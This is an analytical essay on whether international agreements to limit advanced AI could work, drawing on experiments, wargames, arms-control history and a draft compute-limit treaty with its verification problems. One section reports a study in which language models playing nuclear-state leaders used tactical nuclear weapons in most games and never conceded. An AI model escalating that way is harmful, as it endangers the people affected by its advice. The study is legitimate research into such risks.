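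Some of this is confusion, but some people seem to enjoy winning for its own sake. In an earlier experiment by Sheremeta, about two in five subjects spent money to win a prize worth nothing.

Assuming that governments are selfish can therefore be too optimistic. In that version of the contest, overspending by 72% amounts to acting as if the prize were 72% larger. In the earlier catastrophe model, raising the value of victory by the same proportion, from 10 to 17.2, means that a government would race against a restrained rival at any risk of disaster below about 11%, instead of 5.5%. No one has measured whether cabinets overvalue winning to the same degree, but advocates who say their plan works for purely selfish players should check that it also works for players who want to win for its own sake.

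### Disasters that everyone shares

Other experiments have tested whether a common danger makes people cooperate. Manfred Milinski and colleagues (2008) gave each member of a six-person group €40 and let them pay into a common account over ten rounds. If the group failed to raise €120, everyone risked losing whatever they had left. When the risk was 90%, five of ten groups reached the target. At 50% only one did, and at 10% none did.

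At a 90% risk, people who paid their fair share kept €20 each if their group succeeded, while even someone who paid nothing kept only €4 on average if it failed. Half the groups failed anyway, usually because too many members waited for others to pay. Yudkowsky and Soares are probably right that governments would behave differently if they expected a superintelligence to kill everyone. But a shared interest in avoiding the loss was not enough for half of these groups, even though they knew the exact risk and had no rival to beat.

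Groups can find it harder to avoid a disaster when they don't know where the danger begins. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg (2012) let groups negotiate before they contributed. Most groups avoided disaster when they knew how much they had to raise, but they usually failed when they knew only a range. Uncertainty about the disaster's severity made much less difference.

AI looks more like the harder case, because nobody knows how capable a system has to be before its makers lose control of it. A treaty can set a definite limit on training runs, but that limit doesn't give governments the same incentive as a known threshold, since a government may believe nothing will happen if it slightly exceeds the limit.

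### Overconfidence

The last of the six conservative assumptions is that leaders sometimes misjudge. Dominic Johnson, Rose McDermott and colleagues tested one common misjudgement in "Overconfidence in Wargames" (2006). About 200 volunteers played the leaders of countries in a dispute over newly found diamonds. Before playing, each predicted their rank among the players. On average they expected to finish well above the middle, although the average rank in any group is the middle.

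Players with higher expectations were more likely to attack. Men were more overconfident than women and attacked more often. Testosterone levels were related to expectations across the whole sample but not among men or women separately, so the experiment doesn't show that the hormone was responsible.

Heads of government differ from volunteers in a game, and experience might teach leaders caution. But politics may favour confident people, and a leader surrounded by subordinates may hear little bad news. It seems reasonable to assume that leaders are at least as prone to this mistake as anyone else.

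An overconfident leader may underestimate the chance of punishment. In the earlier example, cheating brought a gain of 10 and punishment a loss of 30, so a leader who judged the chance of punishment correctly would comply if it was at least one in three. A leader who thinks the chance is half what it really is will comply only if the real chance is at least two in three. The parties can make up for this with better detection, heavier penalties or public demonstrations that inspectors find what they look for. It would be harder to correct a leader's belief that their own engineers can control a system that others could not.

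Of the critics' arguments about human nature, this is probably the most damaging to AI agreements. It doesn't depend on anyone being violent, and many proposals have no answer to it.

### Role-played AI races

"Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics", by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, describes 43 sessions, held over four years, of Intelligence Rising, a game in which people act out an AI race. Players act as governments and companies, decide what to research, and respond to events and to each other.

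Races often made the simulated world less stable. Players reached international agreements but had trouble keeping them robust. Cybersecurity mattered greatly, because a lead is less useful if a rival can steal the results. Gruetzemacher and colleagues regard cooperation as crucial to avoiding the worst outcomes in the game.

These are observations by the people who ran the sessions, not the results of a controlled experiment. The designers decided in advance which technologies exist and how dangerous they are, so the game cannot provide evidence on either point, but it can show which problems players run into once they accept those premises. The AI Futures Project used role play similarly, running about 25 tabletop exercises while preparing its scenario *AI 2027* (2025). Such exercises are useful for finding moves that a planner had not thought of, but the number that ended well would be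 weak evidence about the real odds.

### From students to ministers

Most of this evidence comes from students playing for small sums. In a 2022 paper, Joshua Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental results from elites and ordinary people and found that the two groups usually responded to the same change in similar ways. This makes it plausible that better information, or the expectation of dealing with each other for longer, would move ministers in the same direction as students.

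Ministers might not cooperate as often as players in experiments do. Brad LeVeck and colleagues (2014) had 102 American policy and business elites, with an average of 21 years' experience, divide a sum of money with another player. They were more likely than students to reject a low offer, even though rejecting it left them with nothing. A government might similarly refuse an AI agreement it considers unfair, even if it would gain from signing.

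Governments also differ from individual players. They have intelligence agencies, legal advisers and rival ministries, which can correct a leader's mistakes or add to them. Their decisions take years and may lead to deaths. Laboratory games can therefore show that a mechanism exists and the direction of its effect, but the percentages they produce apply only to the laboratory.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

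For his 2026 study "AI Arms and Influence", Kenneth Payne, a scholar of strategy at King's College London, had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) instead of people play opposing leaders of nuclear-armed states. In each turn a model assessed the situation, predicted what its opponent would do, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement.

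At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the 21 games, but all-out nuclear attacks were rare. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none chose to concede or surrender. Threats led to escalation more often than to compliance. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games and much more aggressive when it faced a deadline, as the theory of repeated games would predict for a player with few rounds left.

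Earlier models had shown some of these tendencies. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) put five of them in charge of imaginary countries and saw arms races and sudden escalation, including occasional nuclear strikes. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts made similar choices overall but differed significantly on particular actions.

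Human players seem to be more reluctant to use nuclear weapons. In "Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?" (2018), Reid Pauly studied declassified American war games from the Cold War and found that officials and experts rarely chose to use nuclear weapons. The scenarios and rules differed from Payne's, so the comparison is loose.

Payne's results are not evidence that people are aggressive. The models learned from human writing, including a lot of fiction and strategic theory, and companies then trained them further. They had no lives to lose and no citizens to protect. They also behaved differently from one another in the same crisis, which suggests that differences in training mattered more than anything they all learned from humans.

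The results matter to governments that might let AI systems advise or make decisions in a crisis. Deterrence depends on how the other side responds to a threat, and a system that usually answers threats by escalating could make a penalty clause dangerous to invoke. Developers also replace their models every few months, so a ministry that tested one model and found it cautious would have to test its successor before relying on it.

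## The historical record of arms control

For more than a century, governments have agreed to arms limits with rivals they distrusted, so some of the claims behind the charge of naivety can be checked against what happened. Dodge and Hochberg find this history discouraging, mainly because of Versailles and the Soviet Union's record of breaking its promises. The cases below include theirs and several they leave out.

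| Agreement | Who distrusted whom | Limit | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty of Versailles (1919) | The Allies and Germany | A German army of 100,000, with no tanks, submarines or air force | Allied inspectors in Germany until 1927 |
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | The United States, Britain and Japan | Size and total tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers | No inspections, only naval attachés and spies |
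| Baruch Plan (1946, never adopted) | The United States and the Soviet Union | All dangerous nuclear work | An international authority in charge of mines and plants |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Mainly the same two | Making or keeping biological weapons | None, only complaints to the UN Security Council |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty (1987) | The same two | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Inspections for 13 years, with permanent posts outside one factory on each side |
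| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Most of the world's governments | Making, keeping or using chemical weapons | Inspectors at stockpiles and ordinary chemical plants |
| Landmine ban (1997) | Members and neighbours outside the treaty, such as Russia | Anti-personnel mines | Members' own reports and outside campaigners |
| New START (2010) | The United States and Russia | 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each | Data exchanges and short-notice inspections |

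### Versailles and the naval treaty

Germany evaded the Treaty of Versailles from the start. Its army kept a forbidden general staff under another name, a front company in the Netherlands designed submarines, and German officers trained with tanks and aircraft at secret bases in the Soviet Union. In December 1926 the *Manchester Guardian* reported the Soviet dealings, and a former German chancellor denounced them in parliament. The Allied inspectors still left Germany the following month.

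The Allies enforced German disarmament more firmly in the 1920s than in the 1930s. In January 1925 they refused to leave the occupied zone around Cologne on schedule because Germany had not disarmed as required, and they stayed another year. By March 1935, when Hitler announced an air force and conscription, they had no troops left in Germany and little wish to send any. Three months later Britain signed an agreement that let him build a surface fleet up to 35% of the size of its own.

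Dodge and Hochberg are right that the will to enforce was missing. But Versailles is an odd precedent for a negotiated agreement, because the winners wrote it and Germany signed under threat of invasion. Many people in Britain came to think the terms were unfair, which made governments even less willing to fight for them.

The Washington Naval Treaty is closer to what AI negotiators would attempt. The United States, Britain and Japan were starting a battleship race that none of them could comfortably afford. They agreed on fleets in the ratio 5:5:3, with smaller shares for France and Italy. They also mostly stopped building battleships for ten years and scrapped or cancelled dozens of ships. The agreement owed little to goodwill, since American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's instructions during the conference and the American delegates knew how low a ratio Japan would accept.

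Nearly everyone then cheated a little. The treaty let navies convert unfinished battlecruisers into carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but the American *Lexington* and *Saratoga* each weighed nearly 36,000, according to *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996). The United States claimed that another clause allowed the extra weight. The paper also reports that a Japanese cruiser and an Italian one each exceeded their announced size by about 20%. It cites the historian Robert Kaufman, who found that the United States missed most of Japan's violations and that domestic politics discouraged a response to those it knew about.

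The extra tonnage probably didn't decide much. Competition moved to cruisers, because the treaty limited their size but not their number. Japan's navy came to resent the ratio, and in December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty, which it did two years later. An AI agreement that limited only the size of training runs might similarly push rivals to compete in whatever it left out.

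### The order of concessions in the Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority control every dangerous stage of nuclear work, from the uranium mines onward. Under his plan, no veto could protect a violator from punishment, and the United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union replied that the United States should destroy its bombs first and that the veto should stay.

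Each side proposed a sequence of steps that would have left the other exposed. Under the Baruch Plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to inspection and stopped its own research while the United States still had the only bombs. The Soviet proposal would have disarmed the United States before anyone could check what Soviet scientists were doing. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and the Soviet Union tested one in 1949.

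*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Those that discuss the Baruch Plan also cite secrecy, growing Cold War tension, American domestic politics and worries about sovereignty as reasons it failed. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They contrast it with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, under which most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. That treaty became possible once the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading.

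An AI freeze that left American companies in front would probably look to Beijing much as Baruch's plan looked to Moscow.

### Biological and chemical weapons

The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, before there was a treaty. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention and then expanded its programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. Much of the programme was inside Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug company. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected a weapons accident, Moscow blamed infected meat, and some Western scientists found that explanation plausible. The scientist Vladimir Pasechnik revealed the scale of the programme when he defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

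The Soviet biological weapons program is the worst precedent for advocates of AI agreements. The Soviet government violated the Biological Weapons Convention on an enormous scale for about seventeen years, and its rivals had suspicions but no proof. Inspectors might have exposed the program sooner, but they might also have missed it, because the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons.

Inspections might also have corrected the mistaken Soviet belief that the Americans were cheating too. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who defected in 1992, wrote that he had believed this until he visited abandoned American sites in 1991.

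The Chemical Weapons Convention has much stronger checks. The OPCW, an international organisation in The Hague, watched members destroy more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical agents, and the United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023. OPCW inspectors also visit commercial chemical plants, under rules the industry helped design.

Some members still cheated. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus and an American threat of air strikes. It handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons but hid some, and used sarin again in 2017. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian air base, and in 2021 the other members suspended Syria's voting rights. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2017. The next year Britain accused it of using a nerve agent in Salisbury, and Western governments expelled Russian diplomats. Any member can demand a short-notice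 inspection almost anywhere in another member's territory, but none did so in the convention's first 25 years.

The convention can survive this amount of cheating because a few hidden tonnes of sarin don't let a country dominate its rivals. It is therefore a good model for agreements in which small violations do little damage, but not for a ban on superintelligence.

### Missiles, warheads and the end of New START

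Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, with the Soviet Union giving up more than twice as many as the United States. American inspectors lived outside the missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years, until inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. By the American account, Russia began testing a banned cruise missile later that decade. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014, and Russia denied it. The United States left the treaty in 2019 over the alleged violation, and also because it wanted to be free to respond to China, which had never been a party and had many missiles of the kind the treaty banned.

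Russia may have cheated partly because the inspectors had gone, but relations had also got much worse in those years.

New START had similar trouble with inspections. The parties stopped them in 2020 because of the pandemic and extended the treaty for five years in 2021. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, Russia suspended inspections and data exchanges in February 2023 over American support for Ukraine, though Vladimir Putin said it would keep to the treaty's central limits. The Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank, said that little more than good-faith commitments remained.

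In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for another year. Rose Gottemoeller, who had helped negotiate the treaty for the United States, told a Senate committee that the offer was viable. Trump turned it down, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. That ended nearly half a century of nuclear arms treaties between the two countries, as the political science site Good Authority noted. Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, defended the decision by citing Russian violations and above all China, whose stockpile had grown from the low 200s in 2020 to more than 600 warheads, RFE/RL reported. Analysts quoted in SAN's *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?* thought each side could add hundreds of warheads to its existing missiles within a few years.

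Nothing has replaced the treaty. On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but took no steps towards limits, according to Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) adds that they set no timetable. Daryl Kimball, who runs the association, is unimpressed, noting in its *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that the same three governments, with Britain and France, have held a nuclear dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on arms control.

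AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) explains that China has less reason to accept limits because the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000 warheads. Trump said before the summit that when China is asked to stop building warheads, it asks whether he would cut 2,000 of his own. One mildly hopeful sign was that Xi's published statement left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will negotiate.

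The limits outlasted the invasion of Ukraine by almost four years, longer than Gray's paradox would suggest. The treaty was eventually weakened because it covered only two powers while a third was catching up. A Chinese-American agreement on AI could have the same problem if other countries became serious competitors.

### Leaving the landmine ban

In December 1997, 122 countries signed a treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have since left it, the last being Poland on 20 February 2026, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Ukraine has declared its membership suspended during its war, but Canada, the UN and legal specialists say that members have no right to do this. Members can leave with six months' notice, but a country at war stays bound until the war ends.

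All five countries border Russia, which never joined the treaty. *Från umbärlig till nödvändig?*, a study by the Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI), attributes their change of mind mainly to what they learned from the war in Ukraine about Russian strategy and tactics. Political shifts in Finland and the United States also played a part. Finland destroyed about a million mines after it joined in 2012. *Finland's Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push* (Zaghloul, 2026) reports that it now plans to buy a million new ones for €100 million and to start production in 2028.

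These governments complied with the ban for years, decided that it had become dangerous, and left as the treaty allowed. Finland and its neighbours care a lot about their reputation for respecting international law, so their departure counts against Draper's hope that concern for reputation would hold an AI treaty together. About 160 countries remain in the ban, but most of them have no hostile army on their border.

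### Would states have done the same anyway?

A handful of famous cases can't show how often arms control works, so researchers can instead count how often governments keep their treaties. The results look good at first, since most governments keep most of them. In the 1990s a group of scholars, including Abram and Antonia Chayes, concluded that enforcement hardly matters. They thought violations usually come from ambiguous wording, lack of capacity or changing circumstances, and that consultation deals with these better than punishment.

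Downs and colleagues objected that governments choose which treaties to sign, which creates what statisticians call a selection problem. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the school orchestras. She counts wrong notes at concerts, finds no more than in a fully funded district, and decides that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier pieces. In the same way, governments may have a good record of compliance because they mostly promise what they were going to do anyway.

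To judge a treaty's effect, researchers need to know how far it makes its members depart from what they would otherwise have done, which Downs and colleagues call the depth of cooperation. By this standard the early nuclear treaties were shallow. The 1972 interim agreement on strategic weapons froze launchers for land-based missiles at roughly the existing number but let both sides add missiles on submarines. SALT II, signed in 1979, allowed total warheads to grow by 50–70%, which was close to what the two sides were planning. The INF Treaty was deeper, and so was the 1991 START treaty, which cut the delivery vehicles it covered by about 30% and warheads by about 40%.

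Deeper agreements need stronger enforcement because countries gain more by breaking them. In one model of a trade deal, two countries start with 100% tariffs. A 5% cut will hold if cheating suspends cooperation for two periods. A 37% cut holds only if cheating ends cooperation for good, and no threat to stop cooperating will support a deeper cut.

Estimates of a treaty's depth depend on guesses about what governments would have done without it, and governments don't always carry out their plans to build more missiles. A shallow agreement can also help governments reach a deeper one later. American and Soviet officials spent years arguing over how to count launchers before the two countries accepted inspectors at their bases. Still, the argument about depth undermines any claim that a ban on superintelligence would hold because governments usually comply with treaties. Their record of compliance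 is better evidence that they would keep to modest measures, such as shared testing.

The same problem affects research on the NPT. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 of 100 countries have no interest in nuclear weapons and 20 want them. All 80 join the treaty, as do 5 of the 20, and joining changes nobody's behaviour. About 6% of members then pursue the bomb, compared with 100% of outsiders, which makes the treaty look extremely effective.

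The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in "Do Arms Control Treaties Work?" (2016). They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in a given year, then matched members with non-members that were similar in this likelihood and in other characteristics. If the matching is good, the countries in each pair were about equally interested in nuclear weapons, and any remaining difference in whether they pursued them comes from the treaty. They estimated that a member had a 1.14% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 6.65% for a non-member.

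*Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls Fuhrmann and Lupu's study the most advanced attempt so far to measure the treaty's effect. Of the thirteen quantitative studies that Fuhrmann and Lupu surveyed, six had linked the treaty to less proliferation and seven had found mixed results or no significant relationship. Their own study's remaining weakness is that governments hide their interest in the bomb, so two countries that look alike in the data may differ greatly in how much they want it. These hidden differences would have to be large to reverse the study's result, but nobody can rule them out, and CSIS suspects that statistics may never settle the question.

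The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty has an impressive record. Only North Korea has withdrawn, and no country has built nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards, according to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*. The treaty probably restrained some governments, though how much is unknown. The two superpowers also pressed weaker countries to comply, and nobody is in a position to do that to the United States and China over AI.

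### How well Dodge and Hochberg's history holds up

Dodge and Hochberg argue that a treaty binds a country with the rule of law and leaves a dictatorship free to cheat. The Biological Weapons Convention supports this argument better than anything they cite, but they never mention it. The United States gave up its biological weapons while the Soviet Union expanded its own behind a civilian front. Japan also concealed much of its extra tonnage, Syria concealed the sarin it kept, and Russia concealed its banned missile in the early years. But Germany's decisive violations of the Treaty of Versailles were open, and nobody punished them.

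But governments have also caught cheating and reversed it. In 1983 American satellites found a radar near Krasnoyarsk that broke the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The United States complained for years and made clear it would not conclude a strategic arms treaty while the radar stood. In 1989 the Soviet Union admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle it. The radar was enormous and took years to build, so the case is more encouraging for limits on giant data centres than for limits on algorithms.

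States legally left several of the treaties or let them expire. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty, several of Russia's neighbours withdrew from the landmine ban, and New START expired. Advocates of AI agreements have given much more thought to secret breakout than to open withdrawal. Formal notice at least warns the other parties, but AI could advance a great deal during a six-month notice period.

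Dodge and Hochberg leave out the destruction of the INF missiles and the declared chemical stockpiles. They also leave out the fall in the world's nuclear warheads from a peak of 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, which the non-profit NTI credits partly to treaties. They could fairly reply that most of this happened while the Soviet Union was changing or collapsing. Downs and colleagues make the same point, comparing it to judging NATO's influence on Germany by how Germany behaved during the war. But the INF Treaty came four years before the collapse, and by then Soviet leaders had decided that they wanted a deal. Rivals can evidently make deep cuts when the leaders on both sides want to, but it's much less clear that outsiders can make leaders want such cuts.

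Two of their other arguments are weaker. They say arms control kept the United States from learning about the weapons it restricted, while a dishonest opponent kept learning. That is plausible for biological weapons, but American inspectors learned a great deal about Soviet and Russian forces under the INF Treaty and New START. They also treat Atoms for Peace as a failure of control, but its main purpose was to share nuclear technology.

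Critics reasonably suspect that China would sign only to gain an advantage, but the same suspicion applies to the United States. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) describes how the Nixon administration pursued disarmament, stability and American advantage in negotiating the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the Soviet Union still signed.

### The nuclear analogy and its critics

Some sceptics think these precedents hardly matter because a global pause on AI will almost certainly not happen. Governments limited nuclear weapons after everyone had seen what one did to a city, but they would have to stop superintelligence before it exists. The danger is hard to picture and easy to dismiss as science fiction, and leading researchers disagree about it. The sceptics add that nobody sold nuclear weapons for profit during the Cold War, while AI companies sell a technology that helps with programming,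 medicine and much else. A country with enough bombs to destroy its enemies also gains little from bigger ones, but there is no obvious point at which more intelligence stops being useful.

The argument about timing is strong, but the historical record only partly supports it. Governments have banned some weapons before anyone used them. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty prohibited nuclear weapons in orbit, and a 1995 protocol prohibited lasers designed to blind soldiers. These agreements were shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense, since nobody badly wanted the weapons. In the nuclear case, a demonstration was not enough to produce agreement. Baruch presented his plan less than a year after the bombing of Hiroshima, but the superpowers did not agree even to a partial test ban until 1963, after they had nearly gone to war over Cuba.

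The commercial objection is probably the hardest to answer, because a pause would stop AI companies from improving their main product. Advocates can point out that the Chemical Weapons Convention opens ordinary factories to inspectors, and that the NPT let countries build nuclear power stations. But in both cases governments could forbid the weapon and leave most of the civilian industry alone. Chemical plant owners lose only some time and some secrecy to inspections.

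The Cold War superpowers kept building nuclear weapons long after more of them had stopped being useful. Their huge arsenals eventually made limits easier to accept, because neither side lost much security by giving up its ten-thousandth warhead. AI may have no such point of diminishing returns, so a government that gives up the next generation of it may be giving up something useful.

Sceptics also object that any threshold for training runs or test scores would be arbitrary and open to gaming. They are right, but earlier arms treaties also used arbitrary thresholds, such as 35,000 tons for battleships and a range of 500 kilometres for missiles. Negotiators will probably have to revise AI thresholds much more often, because developers keep finding ways to do more with the same computing power.

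Hatz defends the analogy differently. She accepts that AI is mostly software, is developed mainly by private companies and changes quickly, but argues that nuclear history is useful even where the two technologies differ. It gives researchers a vocabulary for strategic competition, shows them what may fail and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. In a study she reviews, Zaidi and Dafoe find that between 1944 and 1951 serious people considered plans that would normally have looked naive or extreme. The sense of crisis made such plans respectable for a while, and the same could happen after an AI disaster.

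Her defence is persuasive about vocabulary and imagination, but less so about warnings. The Baruch Plan's failure is a warning for AI only if the reasons for it apply again, and researchers still have to show that they do. The plan failed because it preserved one side's lead, and that reason does seem to apply to AI. Boudreaux and colleagues trace the NPT's success to mutual vulnerability, and it's harder to say that this applies to AI. They don't expect a comparable AI agreement until the major powers share an idea of what stability between them would mean.

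Several differences make AI harder to limit than nuclear weapons. Anyone who obtains a trained model's weights can copy them, which is impossible with a warhead. Chips aren't radioactive, so they are harder to detect than uranium. Secrecy may not delay the spread of AI for long either. Toby Ord, whose work Hatz also reviews, points out that Soviet spies penetrated even the Manhattan Project, and he expects AI ideas to leak at least as readily.

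Other differences help. Unlike Baruch's plan, a ban on superintelligence would not require any country to give up a weapon it already relies on, because nobody has a superintelligence yet. Advanced chips come from fewer places than uranium does. They also go out of date within several years, while plutonium stays usable for decades, so a country cut off from new chips would gradually fall behind even if it had hidden some. Mauricio Baker studied how inspectors checked nuclear treaties and concludes that the problems of checking an AI treaty could become no harder than those nuclear inspectors have handled before, if governments focus on the chips and start developing the methods early.

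## Technical evidence on checking and enforcing an AI agreement

Baker's optimism about inspections depends on governments focusing on chips. Scher and colleagues focus on chips in their draft agreement, written for governments that don't trust each other. They predict that Beijing and Washington would each assume the other was hiding chips. The draft has fifteen articles with a commentary on each, so critics can look for ways a government could cheat undetected.

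### What the draft agreement requires

The draft limits the computing used to train a model, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training. It measures computing in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic step. The draft would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would not need approval. By mid-2025 developers had trained 50 to 100 models above the 10^24 limit, and anyone can download many of them, so the draft would also ban using more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further.

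These limits are low. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for R1, a model it released in January 2025. Scher and colleagues chose a lower figure partly because nobody knows how much computing a dangerous model needs and partly to leave a margin for better algorithms.

To get approval for a run, a developer would have to show the coalition's technical staff its training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to agree in writing before the run began, and the developer could use only methods from an approved list.

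Governments would also have to declare every cluster of AI chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would have 120 days to register these clusters and bring them into monitored facilities. Owners would keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. After the 120 days, moving chips would require 14 days' notice, and monitors would follow each new chip from the factory to the data centre.

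Better algorithms could still make models more capable without more computing power. The draft would therefore ban or monitor research that improves general-purpose AI, makes it cheaper to train, or lets developers spread training across separate sites. It would also restrict research on better AI chips. Work on particular uses, such as drug discovery, would remain legal. American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to do the restricted research, and would place auditors in some organisations.

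States outside the agreement would be unable to buy AI chips or the machines that make them, although they could rent computing power in members' monitored data centres. This restriction would give even a selfish government a reason to join.

A member that suspected another of cheating would first ask for an explanation, due within five days. It could then request a challenge inspection, which is a visit to a suspected site at 24 hours' notice. No country could be inspected this way more than 20 times a year. But the agreement's Executive Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. The commentary cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as the model, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote to stop it. The convention's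 rule is much better for governments that expect each other to cheat.

After a veto, the accuser would still have its own spies and satellites, and the veto itself would look suspicious. The draft also lets any member with credible evidence take "protective actions" against a country that is trying to build superintelligence. These go as far as cyber sabotage and air strikes, and the council reviews them only afterwards. The other members promise not to treat a measured action as aggression. That promise might hold if the target were a small country, but neither the United States nor China seems likely to honour it after an attack on its own data centres.

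Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, members could leave with a year's notice if they first gave up or destroyed their large chip clusters and chipmaking machines. A government leaving to build superintelligence would refuse. Scher and colleagues mention a stronger option, switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's clusters, but leave it out of the draft.

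### Finding hidden chips

How well a government could hide a forbidden training run depends mostly on how many chips the run used. The training times below are Scher and colleagues' estimates and assume fairly efficient training. The last column gives their judgement of the search for such a run.

| H100s or equivalent | Time to reach 10^22 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Finding the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
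| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | Under 3 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Starting to become quite difficult |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Difficult |

Clusters of between 100 and 1,000 chips are the hardest to police, because they could break the limit within weeks or months and outsiders might never notice them. But a cheat who wanted to catch up with the leading models would need far more than 10^24 FLOP, since some developers had already passed 10^26 by 2025. Reaching 10^26 would take more than three years with 1,000 chips and about four months with 10,000. Because the limit is so low, a cheat with this aim has reason to build a larger cluster, which intelligence services can probably find, as long as algorithms stay the same.

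Large clusters are easy to find because they use so much electricity. An H100 draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw 70 megawatts, not counting cooling. A cluster that size needs heavy transmission lines and gives off heat that satellites can detect. A government might hide it inside a plant that already uses a lot of power, so Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might visit every aluminium smelter. A thousand chips draw only 0.7 megawatts, which hardly stands out from ordinary industrial use.

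For smaller clusters, inspectors would depend more on paperwork. A few companies sell most AI chips, and their records show who bought them. Two or three companies also make most of the special memory these chips need, so inspectors could compare the memory shipped with the chips declared. The records are less useful for chips that buyers have resold. For chips made by the Chinese company Huawei, American inspectors would have to rely on documents from China, the country they suspected.

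People who work on a secret project, such as a data centre's engineers, electricians and suppliers, may also reveal it. The draft would offer asylum to anyone who reported a violation, and to their families. Such reports can come late, as Pasechnik's report on the Soviet biological weapons programme did.

Governments have used all these methods to watch other technologies. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals in place. But no one has used these methods to enforce an AI treaty, and the judgements in the table don't come from trials. A government could test those judgements by having one agency hide a cluster of 1,000 chips and another try to find it. Without such tests, nobody knows whether the chance of detection is close to the 91% needed for deterrence when breakout is worth ten times the penalty.

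### Checking what declared chips are doing

Once inspectors have found a data centre, they need to know whether its chips are training a new model or only running an existing one (inference). With the algorithms of 2025, training requires chips to exchange much more data with each other than inference does, so inspectors could hinder training by replacing the fast cables between chips with slow ones. They could also ask the operator to record what the chips do, then repeat a sample of the work to see whether the results match.

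*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, a post on a forum for AI safety research, considers how strict such checks would have to be. Its author would want at least one of the following before feeling confident that they would slow secret training substantially:

- proof that declared work accounts for more than 95% of the chips' computation or memory, so that little is left for anything else;
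- wiping the chips' memory every few minutes, which would destroy the progress of a training run;
- recomputing the outputs so thoroughly that less than 0.01% of their capacity could carry hidden data.

The author knew of no prototype that had reached any of these levels. Even the 95% standard would only slow a cheat down. In a data centre with 100,000 H100s, the remaining 5% is 5,000 chips, which could reach 10^24 FLOP in a little over two days. Enforcing the draft's limit in the largest data centres would require a much stricter standard, or several checks at once.

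Chips could eventually do some of the checking themselves. Onni Aarne and colleagues estimated in 2024 that it would take two to five years to develop on-chip mechanisms that could withstand a capable government trying to cheat undetected. Weaker versions might take only months. Scher and colleagues saw no significant progress over the following year, so they restarted the two-to-five-year estimate from their own time of writing. They hoped engineers could then refit existing chips in another year or two. In 2025, Nvidia built software that estimates a chip's rough location from delays in its communication with the company's servers, but customers choose whether to install it. The software might help an honest company find stolen chips, but a government hiding a cluster would not install it.

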